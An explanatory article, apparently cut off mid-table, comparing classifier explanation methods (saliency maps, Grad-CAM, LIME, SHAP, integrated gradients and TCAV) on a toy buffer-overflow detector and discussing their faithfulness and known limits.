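# Concept-based, exemplar-based and counterfactual explanations of classifiers, compared with saliency maps and SHAP

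## The questions a classifier's explanation can answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or loan applications into approved and refused. Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples with known answers. The program can be very accurate and still be opaque, because nobody wrote down the rule it follows. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that tries to make such programs understandable to people. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the term back half a century, to the expert systems of the time.

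An explanation of a classifier can be a score for each input feature, a human concept such as "striped", a similar case from the training data, or an altered input that would have received a different output. The best one depends on what the person wants to know.

### From an input to a label

Most classifiers produce a number before they produce a class. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* illustrates this with a spam filter that gives each email a score between 0 and 1, representing the probability that it is spam. Someone then picks a threshold, and every email that scores above it gets the label "spam". Changing the threshold can change an email's label without changing the classifier. For example, emails with scores of 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the first does at 0.95.

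scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide to a widely used programming library, treats these as separate problems: estimating the chance of rain, and deciding whether to take an umbrella. The library cuts at 0.5 unless the programmer sets something else, and the guide warns that this is a poor choice for most purposes. Doctors who screen for tumours would rather chase false alarms than miss a cancer, so they want a lower threshold. In the guide's insurance example the best threshold comes out near 0.02.

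The question "Why is this email in the spam folder?" has two parts, why the email scored 0.51 and why 0.51 was enough to label it spam. Methods that give each feature a number normally divide the score among the features. Methods that search for a change to the input normally look for one that changes the label, so their result depends on the threshold.

### A classifier small enough to check by hand

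A vulnerability detector is a classifier that labels a piece of program code as vulnerable or not. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that nine out of ten papers from the preceding five years posed the task for one function at a time, a function being a named block of code that does one job. The running example is a toy detector of this kind. It detects a classic flaw, listed in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses as *CWE-120*, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input". A program with this flaw copies data into a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory, without first checking that the data fit. Any data that do not fit overwrite the adjacent memory. An attacker who supplies the data may be able to choose what is written there.

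Suppose a function makes two such copies, say of a user name and then of a file name. The toy detector takes three yes/no features as its input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- *a*: the first copy lacks a length check
- *b*: the second copy lacks a length check
- *e*: the data come from outside the program

It then computes the score

f(a, b, e) = e × (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)).

The detector flags the function if outside data reach it and at least one of the two copies lacks its check. In the formula, 1 − a equals 1 when the first copy has its check, and 1 − b equals 1 when the second copy has its check, so their product equals 1 only when both checks are in place. The large bracket subtracts that product from 1, so it equals 1 when at least one check is missing. Multiplying by e makes the score 0 unless the data come from outside.

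Of the eight possible inputs (a, b, e), three get a score of 1, namely (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the other five get 0. Any threshold between 0 and 1 therefore gives the same labels, so the complication about thresholds does not arise. The input to be explained is (1, 1, 1), in which both checks are missing and the data come from outside. Its score is 1 and its label is "vulnerable".

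A real detector works on the code itself and may contain millions of internal numbers, so no one can read its rule directly as they can here. The toy detector is useful because anyone can compare an explanation with the formula and see what it gets right and what it leaves out. The phrase "at least one" is the awkward part of the formula, because two missing checks produce the same result as one.

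### What the label leaves open

A programmer who receives only "vulnerable, score 1" knows that something is wrong with the function but not where to look. Other people have different questions about a classifier. Liao and Varshney list developers who want to debug it, managers who must decide whether to adopt it, decision-makers who use its outputs, people whose lives the outputs affect, and regulators who audit it.

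A developer can't tell from a good accuracy figure alone whether a detector has learned to recognize vulnerabilities. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* found that a detector could score highly on popular vulnerability datasets using only how often each word occurs in a function, ignoring word order. Order matters a great deal in code (a length check doesn't protect a copy that runs before it), so a detector that does well this way has probably picked up something about vocabulary. The paper also found that many vulnerable functions are vulnerable only because of how other parts of the program call them, which a detector that receives one function at a time cannot take into account.

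The decision-maker only has to decide whether to follow the classifier in a particular case. Needs also change over time. In Liao and Varshney's example, a doctor who starts using a program that predicts patients' risks first wants an overview of how it behaves. Later, when seeing a patient, the doctor wants to know the reasons for that patient's result.

For people affected by a classifier's decision, the clearest example comes from a court case. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, named in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how it had reached that rating, the firm replied that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU data protection law gives people in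 her position a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise or intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

### Four questions

*Questioning the AI* (2020) treats an explanation as an answer to a question, usually a "why" question, that depends on who is asking. Liao and Varshney report that the paper's interviews with 20 designers, covering 16 applications of machine learning, yielded more than 50 questions that users ask. Some concern the training data or the error rate. Others concern how the classifier reached an output or could have reached a different one, and these are the questions that the different styles of explanation address.

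**Which features counted?** *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases this question as which features mattered, and by how much. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. The best-known kinds are SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory, and saliency maps, which colour in the regions of an image. For the toy detector, an attribution consists of three numbers, one each for a, b and e. Sarpong and Commey argue that no method can produce these numbers without assumptions, because how much a feature mattered always depends on what it is compared with. They also warn against reading attributions as causes, since a high score does not, without further assumptions, predict what would happen if somebody changed that feature in the world.

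**Which concept was present?** Individual features, such as one pixel of a photograph, often mean nothing to a person. A concept-based explanation replaces them with concepts, which are properties that people can name. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of measuring how sensitive the output "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. Concept-based explanation is harder for a real detector than for the toy detector, whose features a and b are already concepts. A real detector receives the words and symbols of the code, and "missing length check" is the absence of something that could have been on any of several lines. Concept-based methods also came into practical use later. Liao and Varshney's table, which matches users' questions to methods available in open-source toolkits, lists no concept-based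 methods.

**Which cases does this one resemble?** An exemplar-based explanation shows the person a case to inspect, which may be a similar case from the training data, a typical member of the class, or a case that influenced the classifier. For the toy detector, it might be another function already known to be vulnerable, presented as similar to the new one. The person then has to work out how the two are alike. An expert may notice a similarity that no list of features would have captured, but may just as easily settle on one that played no part in the classifier's output.

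**What change would alter the result?** A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, usually as close as possible to the original, that receives a different output. In an example from Bodria and colleagues, a classifier labels the film review "The movie is not that bad" as positive, but labels it as negative when the word "not" is removed. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) connects this style with "why not" questions, such as why a loan was not approved. Liao and Varshney separate two motives for wanting such an explanation. Someone surprised by an output wants to know what set it apart from the one they expected, while someone harmed by an output wants to know how to get a different one and needs a change they can actually make. "Be ten years younger" may be a correct counterfactual, but that person can't act on it.

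The word "why" obscures these differences. Liao and Varshney's table lists both feature scores and similar cases as answers to "why this output?", but a person given one may still lack the information the other would have provided. Dun & Bradstreet's reply to CK was about weights, and she could not tell from it what in her data had caused the application to fail.

### One output or the whole classifier

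A local explanation concerns a single output. A global explanation concerns the classifier's behaviour over all its inputs. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, make the difference exact for one simple type of explanation, a small set K of features that more or less settles the output. Take an applicant x, fix the features in K at this applicant's values, and draw everything else at random to get another applicant z. The local relevance of K is the probability that both receive the same label:

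P[ f(z) = f(x) ], where z agrees with x on K.

For the global relevance, x is random too, so the formula gives an average over all applicants.

Their example is a lender's classifier that uses age, income and the ratio of debt to income. It refuses an applicant who has little debt but whose income is below its cut-off. Income alone explains this refusal well, because nearly anyone with that income would also be refused. Income alone may predict decisions across all applicants badly, because many of those decisions depend on income and debt together. An explanation that cites only income can therefore be true of this refusal but misleading about the lender's overall policy. The set K has to be small in both cases, because people can keep track of only about four or five interacting variables. The global version is easier to compute, at least when the features vary independently of one another.

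Each of the four questions can be asked globally, about the whole classifier, or locally, about a single case. A few representative cases with their outputs can serve as a global explanation, and Amgoud and Cooper work out global counterfactuals as well as the local ones that most existing methods produce. For the toy detector, the formula in plain words is a global explanation, and an answer to "why did (1, 1, 1) score 1?" is a local one.

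### Opaque classifiers and readable ones

A post hoc explanation is computed for a classifier after training, without changing it. The alternative is a classifier that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules or a shallow decision tree, where a person can follow the path from input to label. A concept bottleneck model, a more elaborate design of this kind, first predicts named concepts and then computes the label from those concepts alone.

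Liao and Varshney say that readable classifiers are often, but far from always, less accurate than opaque ones, and that a simple model can match an opaque one on well-structured data with meaningful features. Developers still choose opaque models, partly for performance and partly because they take less work to set up or come ready-made. Most post hoc methods approximate the model they explain. A common one fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs near a single input, which will miss some corner cases. Liao and Varshney do not think this rules such methods out. Somebody who has to diagnose a fault precisely may need the whole causal chain, but a rough rule can be enough for somebody who only wants to predict what the classifier will do next.

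### Faithful and convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers had tended to conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computes, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on reasons that people wrote can give fluent reasons for every output of a classifier, with no guarantee that those reasons have anything to do with how the classifier reached that output. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads such a text beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

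CK's case was partly an example of this. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested she was creditworthy, while the profiling behind the refusal had produced the opposite result. The Court of Justice asked for the procedure and principles "actually applied", which is close to a legal demand for faithfulness.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if they understood the classifier well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it. If people work better with the explanation in front of them, that does not show it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg's counterexample is a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and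 their decisions would improve, even though no highlight reflects what the classifier computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that when people call a design inherently interpretable, that claim needs testing like any other.

Researchers can test faithfulness only indirectly. They can delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or check whether similar inputs with similar outputs receive similar explanations. Each test relies on its own assumptions. The deletion test assumes that features contribute independently, which is false even for the toy detector, where the effect of a missing check depends on whether the other check is missing too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that current methods in general give researchers only proxies for faithfulness, and that different proxies may capture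 different aspects of it. Jacovi and Goldberg would replace the yes-or-no verdict with an assessment of how faithful a method is, for which classifier and on which inputs.

Nobody needs a proxy for the toy detector, because the formula describes it completely. Suppose a tool attached the note "flagged because the function calls an unsafe copy routine" to the input (1, 1, 1). Most programmers would find that plausible, but it is unfaithful because the detector has no feature that records which routine the function calls.

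## Saliency maps and SHAP

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM compute feature attributions from the derivatives of a neural network. LIME fits a small linear model around the input, and SHAP averages the change in the classifier's output when a feature is added to different sets of the other features. These methods produce quite different numbers for the toy detector at (1, 1, 1), and each set is correct by its method's definition.

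### Gradient saliency

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest image classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network has no single weight per pixel, but close to one particular image I₀ a linear function approximates its score S for a class:

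S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀.

The vector w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the image, so it holds the rate at which the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The saliency map shows the absolute value of each entry or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across each pixel's three channels. One backward pass through the network yields all the entries, so the map is quick to compute.

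The toy detector's features are only ever 0 or 1, but its formula accepts fractions, so it has a gradient too:

∂f/∂a = e(1 − b), ∂f/∂b = e(1 − a), ∂f/∂e = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

At (1, 1, 1) these equal 0, 0 and 1. A saliency map would highlight "the data come from outside" and neither of the missing length checks, although the missing checks are the faults. The derivatives are correct, because while the second check is missing, a small change to *a* has no effect on the score, which has already reached its ceiling. This is called saturation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates it with a network much like the toy detector, in which two inputs are on and either would be enough. The paper adds that switching off one input at a time also fails, because the other input keeps the score where it was.

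### Grad-CAM

Many image classifiers are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records where its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, where the patterns are complex enough to match parts of objects but still have positions. The method has four steps:

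1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A₁, A₂, … of that layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients within each map k to get one weight, αₖ.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together, and replace negative totals with 0.

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for the networks in the paper, which the program enlarges to cover the image. The heatmap is specific to a class, so in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for "cat" covers only the cat. Guided backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gives nearly the same picture for both animals. Grad-CAM's heatmap is too coarse to show whether the network responded to the cat's stripes or its ears. Grad-CAM does not apply to the toy detector, which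 has no feature maps. However, saturation can also affect Grad-CAM's weights αₖ, because they are averages of gradients.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that would work on any classifier, including one whose internals are out of reach. LIME needs only the outputs. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many copies of the input with random parts removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear formula g to the outputs f by minimizing

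Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

D(x, z) is the distance between the original x and the altered copy z, so π(z) gives close copies more weight than distant ones. The coefficients of g are the scores, and a cap on the number of parts in g keeps the explanation short.

Somebody has to choose σ, which sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. If σ is very small, only (1, 1, 1) and its three nearest neighbours count in the toy example, and the fit gives 0 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 1 for *e*, the same as the gradient. If all eight inputs count equally, it gives 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, plus a constant of −1/4. The missing checks now have non-zero weights, but the fit is poor. It predicts a score of 1/2 for a function with both checks repaired, (0, 0, 1), while the detector's actual score is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a classifier is strongly non-linear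 even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. LIME can at least measure how well its formula fits and show that to the user. The choice of parts also limits what LIME can explain. For example, no list of patches can explain a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because of an overall sepia tint.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, in which the features are the players and the classifier's score is what they win. The score of feature i is

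φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S of features that leaves out i.

F is the set of all features, and |F| is the number of features. The value v(S) is the classifier's score when only the features in S are "present". The right-hand bracket is the change in the score when feature i is added to S. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The formula therefore gives the average change in the score when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

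A baseline input supplies the values of absent features. Take (0, 0, 0), a function with both checks in place and no outside data. The score jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as *e* and at least one of *a* and *b* are present. There are six orderings:

- *e*, *a*, *b*: the score jumps when *a* arrives
- *e*, *b*, *a*: it jumps when *b* arrives
- *a*, *e*, *b* and *b*, *e*, *a*: it jumps when *e* arrives
- *a*, *b*, *e* and *b*, *a*, *e*: it again jumps when *e* arrives

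So *e* gets 4/6, or 2/3, and *a* and *b* get 1/6 each.

These scores add up to 1, the detector's score for the input minus its score for the baseline. The scores always add up to this difference, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and others call completeness. Lundberg and Lee add two more properties, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets 0. Consistency means that if the classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. They showed that among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values have all three properties.

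They also found that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if its weights follow a particular formula instead of the distance rule, and they called this version Kernel SHAP. For three features, the formula forces an exact fit at the baseline and the input and weights the other six combinations equally. The regression on the toy detector then gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3.

### Why computed SHAP values are estimates

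Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so for large inputs, programs sample some of the subsets or orderings instead of evaluating the full sum. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) notes that regression-based estimates such as Kernel SHAP's are biased. Given enough samples, the paper's tree-based estimator can have an error several orders of magnitude lower than the previous best.

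SHAP also approximates v(S) itself, and more computation does not improve this approximation. Most classifiers cannot run with features missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over all inputs that share the known features. Because that average is hard to obtain, in practice they assume that features are independent and fill in the missing ones with values from other data. The resulting inputs can combine values that never occur together in reality.

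Respecting the correlations can instead give credit to a feature the model doesn't use. Suppose the toy detector also received a feature *d*, "the function parses network packets", but didn't use it. Functions that parse packets usually handle outside data, so knowing *d* raises the expected score, and *d* gets credit. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out, only the "interventional" variant, which fills the gaps independently, guarantees a score of 0 for an unused feature.

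### The baseline changes the ranking

The Shapley values can also be computed with the baseline (0, 0, 1), a function that receives outside data but has both checks in place. The feature *e* has the same value in this baseline and in the input, so it cannot change the score and gets 0. The score jumps when the first of the two checks is removed. The feature for that check is *a* in half of the orderings and *b* in the other half, so each gets 1/2. A third option is to use all eight inputs as the background and average over them, much as SHAP averages over a dataset.

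| Scores for the input (1, 1, 1) | *a* | *b* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, nearest inputs only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, all eight inputs weighted equally | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Shapley, baseline (0, 0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley, average over all eight inputs | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 |

The top feature under one baseline comes last under another, but both rankings are valid. With (0, 0, 0) as the baseline, the scores compare the function with one that is safe in every respect. With (0, 0, 1), they compare it with its own repaired version, which is usually the more useful baseline for a programmer fixing the code. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They use a blank image for handwritten digits, and typical letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the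 sequence for DNA.

Integrated gradients, proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), also requires a choice of baseline. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies that average by the feature's change. This solves saturation, because the gradient of *a* is above 0 partway along the line even though it is 0 at the end. For the toy detector, the results match the Shapley values under both single baselines, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

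They suggested a black image as the natural baseline for object recognition. Tables of personal or financial data rarely have a neutral reference point, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes, and replacing absent values with zeros, means or medians can fundamentally change the scores. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the common remedy of averaging over many baselines drawn from the data. This makes the scores more stable, but the toy example's last row shows that averaging is also a choice of baseline and gives its own scores. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), when researchers test faithfulness by deleting high-scoring features, their ranking of attribution methods also depends heavily on what replaces those features. Sarpong and Commey conclude that anyone who publishes a heatmap should also publish the assumptions behind it.

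Even with the most useful baseline, the programmer can't tell from the scores which repairs will clear the flag. The detector still outputs 1 at (0, 1, 1), so repairing one copy removes none of the problem, although scores of 1/2 and 1/2 suggest it would remove half. A different detector, f′ = e × a × b, flags a function only if *both* checks are missing. With baseline (0, 0, 1), its Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are also 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but repairing either copy clears its flag, whereas the original detector requires the programmer to repair both.

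### From scores to behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result of this kind. Their user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature changes within some range around the input, for instance whether it goes up or down, and sees nothing but the attribution. The theorem has these premises:

- The attribution method is complete, so that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline.
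- It is linear, so that when features do not interact, each gets the score it would get alone.
- The classifier comes from a rich family, one that includes simple functions made of straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks qualify.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the conditions on the method, so no rule for interpreting their scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing across all classifiers in the family. The proof holds the classifier's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function far away, near the baseline, to give the score any chosen value. A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of 0 doesn't imply that the feature has no effect.

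Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether these failures occur in ordinary trained networks, since training might not produce the worst-case functions. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then checked whether the scores revealed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were near random guessing almost throughout. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The tabular results are harder to dismiss than the image results, because each image "feature" was a single pixel and few people ask what one pixel does.

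All the methods do work when the classifier is linear, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature many times and running the classifier on each version. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to ten features over 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. SHAP can still divide a difference in output among the features, but the theorem rules out using it, without further assumptions, to tell people what to change.

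*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit, which applies when two features carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate classifiers may then rely more on different features. Faithful rankings for the two classifiers would put the features in opposite orders, so a ranking that stays the same for both must either misdescribe one classifier or leave the two features unranked.

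### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva criticized Shapley values themselves. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), they describe a decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant to the prediction. A feature is irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break that guarantee.

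*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example in which SHAP assigns a score of 0 to the only relevant feature and a positive score to an irrelevant one. A model has two yes/no features, x₁ and x₂. It outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output over all four inputs is 3/4. Learning x₁ first raises the average by 1/4, to 1. Learning x₂ first raises it to 5/4, and learning x₁ second then lowers it by 1/4, to 1. SHAP averages the two changes due to x₁, which gives x₁ a score of 0. The same method gives x₂ a score of 1/4.

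A defender of SHAP can accept these numbers, because the model does use x₂, just not when x₁ = 1, so the rule that unused features get 0 does not apply. The scores measure how the average output changes as the features become known, and knowing x₂ does change it. But the example refutes the way most users read the scores, with 0 meaning that a feature "played no part". *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows that such cases exist for yes/no functions of every even number of features from four upwards, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar cases for models whose output varies smoothly. These results do not establish how often trained classifiers behave this way.

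Létoffé and colleagues also propose corrected scores, which keep the Shapley formula but redefine v(S) as 1 if the features in S guarantee the output and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. No fast exact algorithm for these scores is known, so their tool, nuSHAP, estimates them, and for complex models it checks the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. They compared its top-ranked features with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is fair for the handwritten digits, where the average overlap was 0.00, but not for the small iris dataset, where it was 0.84. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the different definitions from that of each tool's estimation error.

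For the toy detector, the corrected scores are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same as with baseline (0, 0, 0), so the correction alone doesn't help the programmer. The sets the scores are based on do help the programmer. The smallest sets that guarantee the label are {*a*, *e*} and {*b*, *e*}, and the smallest sets that can change the label when altered are {*e*} and {*a*, *b*}. The set {*a*, *b*} shows what the scores don't, that both copies need repair.

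### Maps that ignore the network

An older objection is that some saliency methods produce maps that do not depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), argued that such maps are useless for debugging the network. To test for this, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, all at once or layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM, called Guided Grad-CAM, among the methods whose maps did not depend on the weights or the data.

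Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for deep networks, do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggested that the original tasks had confounded the results, and introduced new ones in which each image contains several objects but only one determines the label. Even guided backpropagation passed on these. The paper still supports the principle behind the test, and a method that fails on a well-designed task is not worth using. But passing is not enough, because the plain gradient passes and still gives 0 to both faults in the toy detector.

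### Pointing to a suspect region

Attribution is most useful when someone needs to know where to look first. Simonyan and colleagues used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest, with a network trained only on labels and not on object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which trained on positions. Selvaraju and colleagues later compared methods on the same network and found an error for the top-ranked class of 56.5% for Grad-CAM and 61.1% for the plain gradient. These figures measure whether a map finds the object, so a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the background would score badly.

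These methods vary greatly in how much computation they need. A gradient map takes one backward pass, while integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network. In 2016, LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes to explain a large image network's prediction for one photograph. LIME and Kernel SHAP work on any classifier whose outputs are available, so a developer can use them to compare quite different models in the same terms.

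Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of messages it had not seen. But LIME's scores for one message put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A developer who suspects a word like this doesn't need to trust its exact score, because they can delete the word and run the classifier again to see whether the label changes. As with the two missing checks, though, a second header word may be enough to keep the label the same.

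## Finding human concepts inside a trained classifier

An image classifier's input features are pixels and its class labels are words such as "zebra". A concept such as "striped" is neither, so if the network responds to stripes, it does so somewhere between the two. Adding up pixel scores from many photographs won't reveal this response, because the same pixel may lie on a stripe in one photograph and in the sky in another. In the toy detector, the concept "missing length check" spans the features *a* and *b*, since it is present if either copy lacks its check.

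The methods in this section are post hoc. They look for concepts in a network that, unlike a concept bottleneck model, was not trained to recognize them.

### Testing for a named concept

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers that one layer passes to the next are its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, which represents a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer. To test whether "striped" matters to the label "zebra", an analyst goes through five steps:

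1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the training data.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the chosen layer's activations, f(x), for each picture x.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector v has length 1, stands perpendicular to the boundary, and points towards the striped pictures.
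4. For each picture of a zebra, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move in the direction v.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

The rate in step 4 is a directional derivative,

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where h is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the class score. Gradient saliency uses the same kind of derivative, but takes it for one pixel at a time. The TCAV score is a global explanation, because it covers a whole class. It counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a barely measurable effect weighs as much as a strong one.

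Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, each with a different random set, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. They rejected "dotted" for zebras on this test, although the concept had scored highly at one layer.

In two widely used image networks, TCAV showed that the concept "red" influenced the classification of fire engines and "female" that of aprons, although neither concept was among the networks' labels. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define the concept. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm influenced predictions of grade 1, although doctors associate that sign with a higher grade. The network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor consulted for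 the study wanted to tell the network to give the sign less weight.

The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment in which the experimenters could check its answers. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions of the data in which different shares of the captions were wrong. To see what each network had learned to use, they tested it on photographs without captions. The networks recognized cabs mainly from the image, however reliable the captions had been, while for cucumbers some used the caption more. TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed this pattern. The setting was easy, though, with three classes and two concepts that the experimenters could separate cleanly.

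### Sensitivity and causal effect

The toy detector has no inner layers, so let its three features serve as the activations. The examples of "missing length check" are the six inputs with at least one check missing, and the counterexamples are the two inputs with both checks in place. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both sets is the plane a + b = 1/2, and the direction perpendicular to it is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The derivative of the score in that direction is

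S(a, b, e) = e(2 − a − b)/√2.

| Vulnerable input | Derivative towards the concept | Score once both checks are in place |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 1/√2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1/√2 | 0 |

Two of the three derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 2/3. Yet removing the concept lowers the detector's score from 1 to 0 in all three cases. TCAV counts the function with the most missing checks as insensitive to missing checks, which is another instance of the saturation problem.

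The derivative measures sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the activations shift slightly towards the concept. A causal effect is the difference in output between an input with the concept and the same input without it. In the caption experiment, Kim and colleagues checked sensitivity against the effect of removing captions, and the two measures agreed. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much they can differ in a trained network.

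The method needs a model of which concepts influence which others, and an image generator that can redraw a photograph with a concept added or removed. It runs the classifier on the redrawn photographs and computes the probability that the change is enough to switch the label. One tested classifier labels celebrities' faces as young or old. For people without grey hair whom it labelled young, adding grey hair switched the label with probability 0.318 (0.580 for men and 0.181 for women). Adding glasses almost never switched it.

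A second classifier labels faces as attractive or not. For women whom it had labelled not attractive, the two measures came out as follows (the last column covers young women only):

| Change | TCAV score | Probability that the label switches |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 0.034 |
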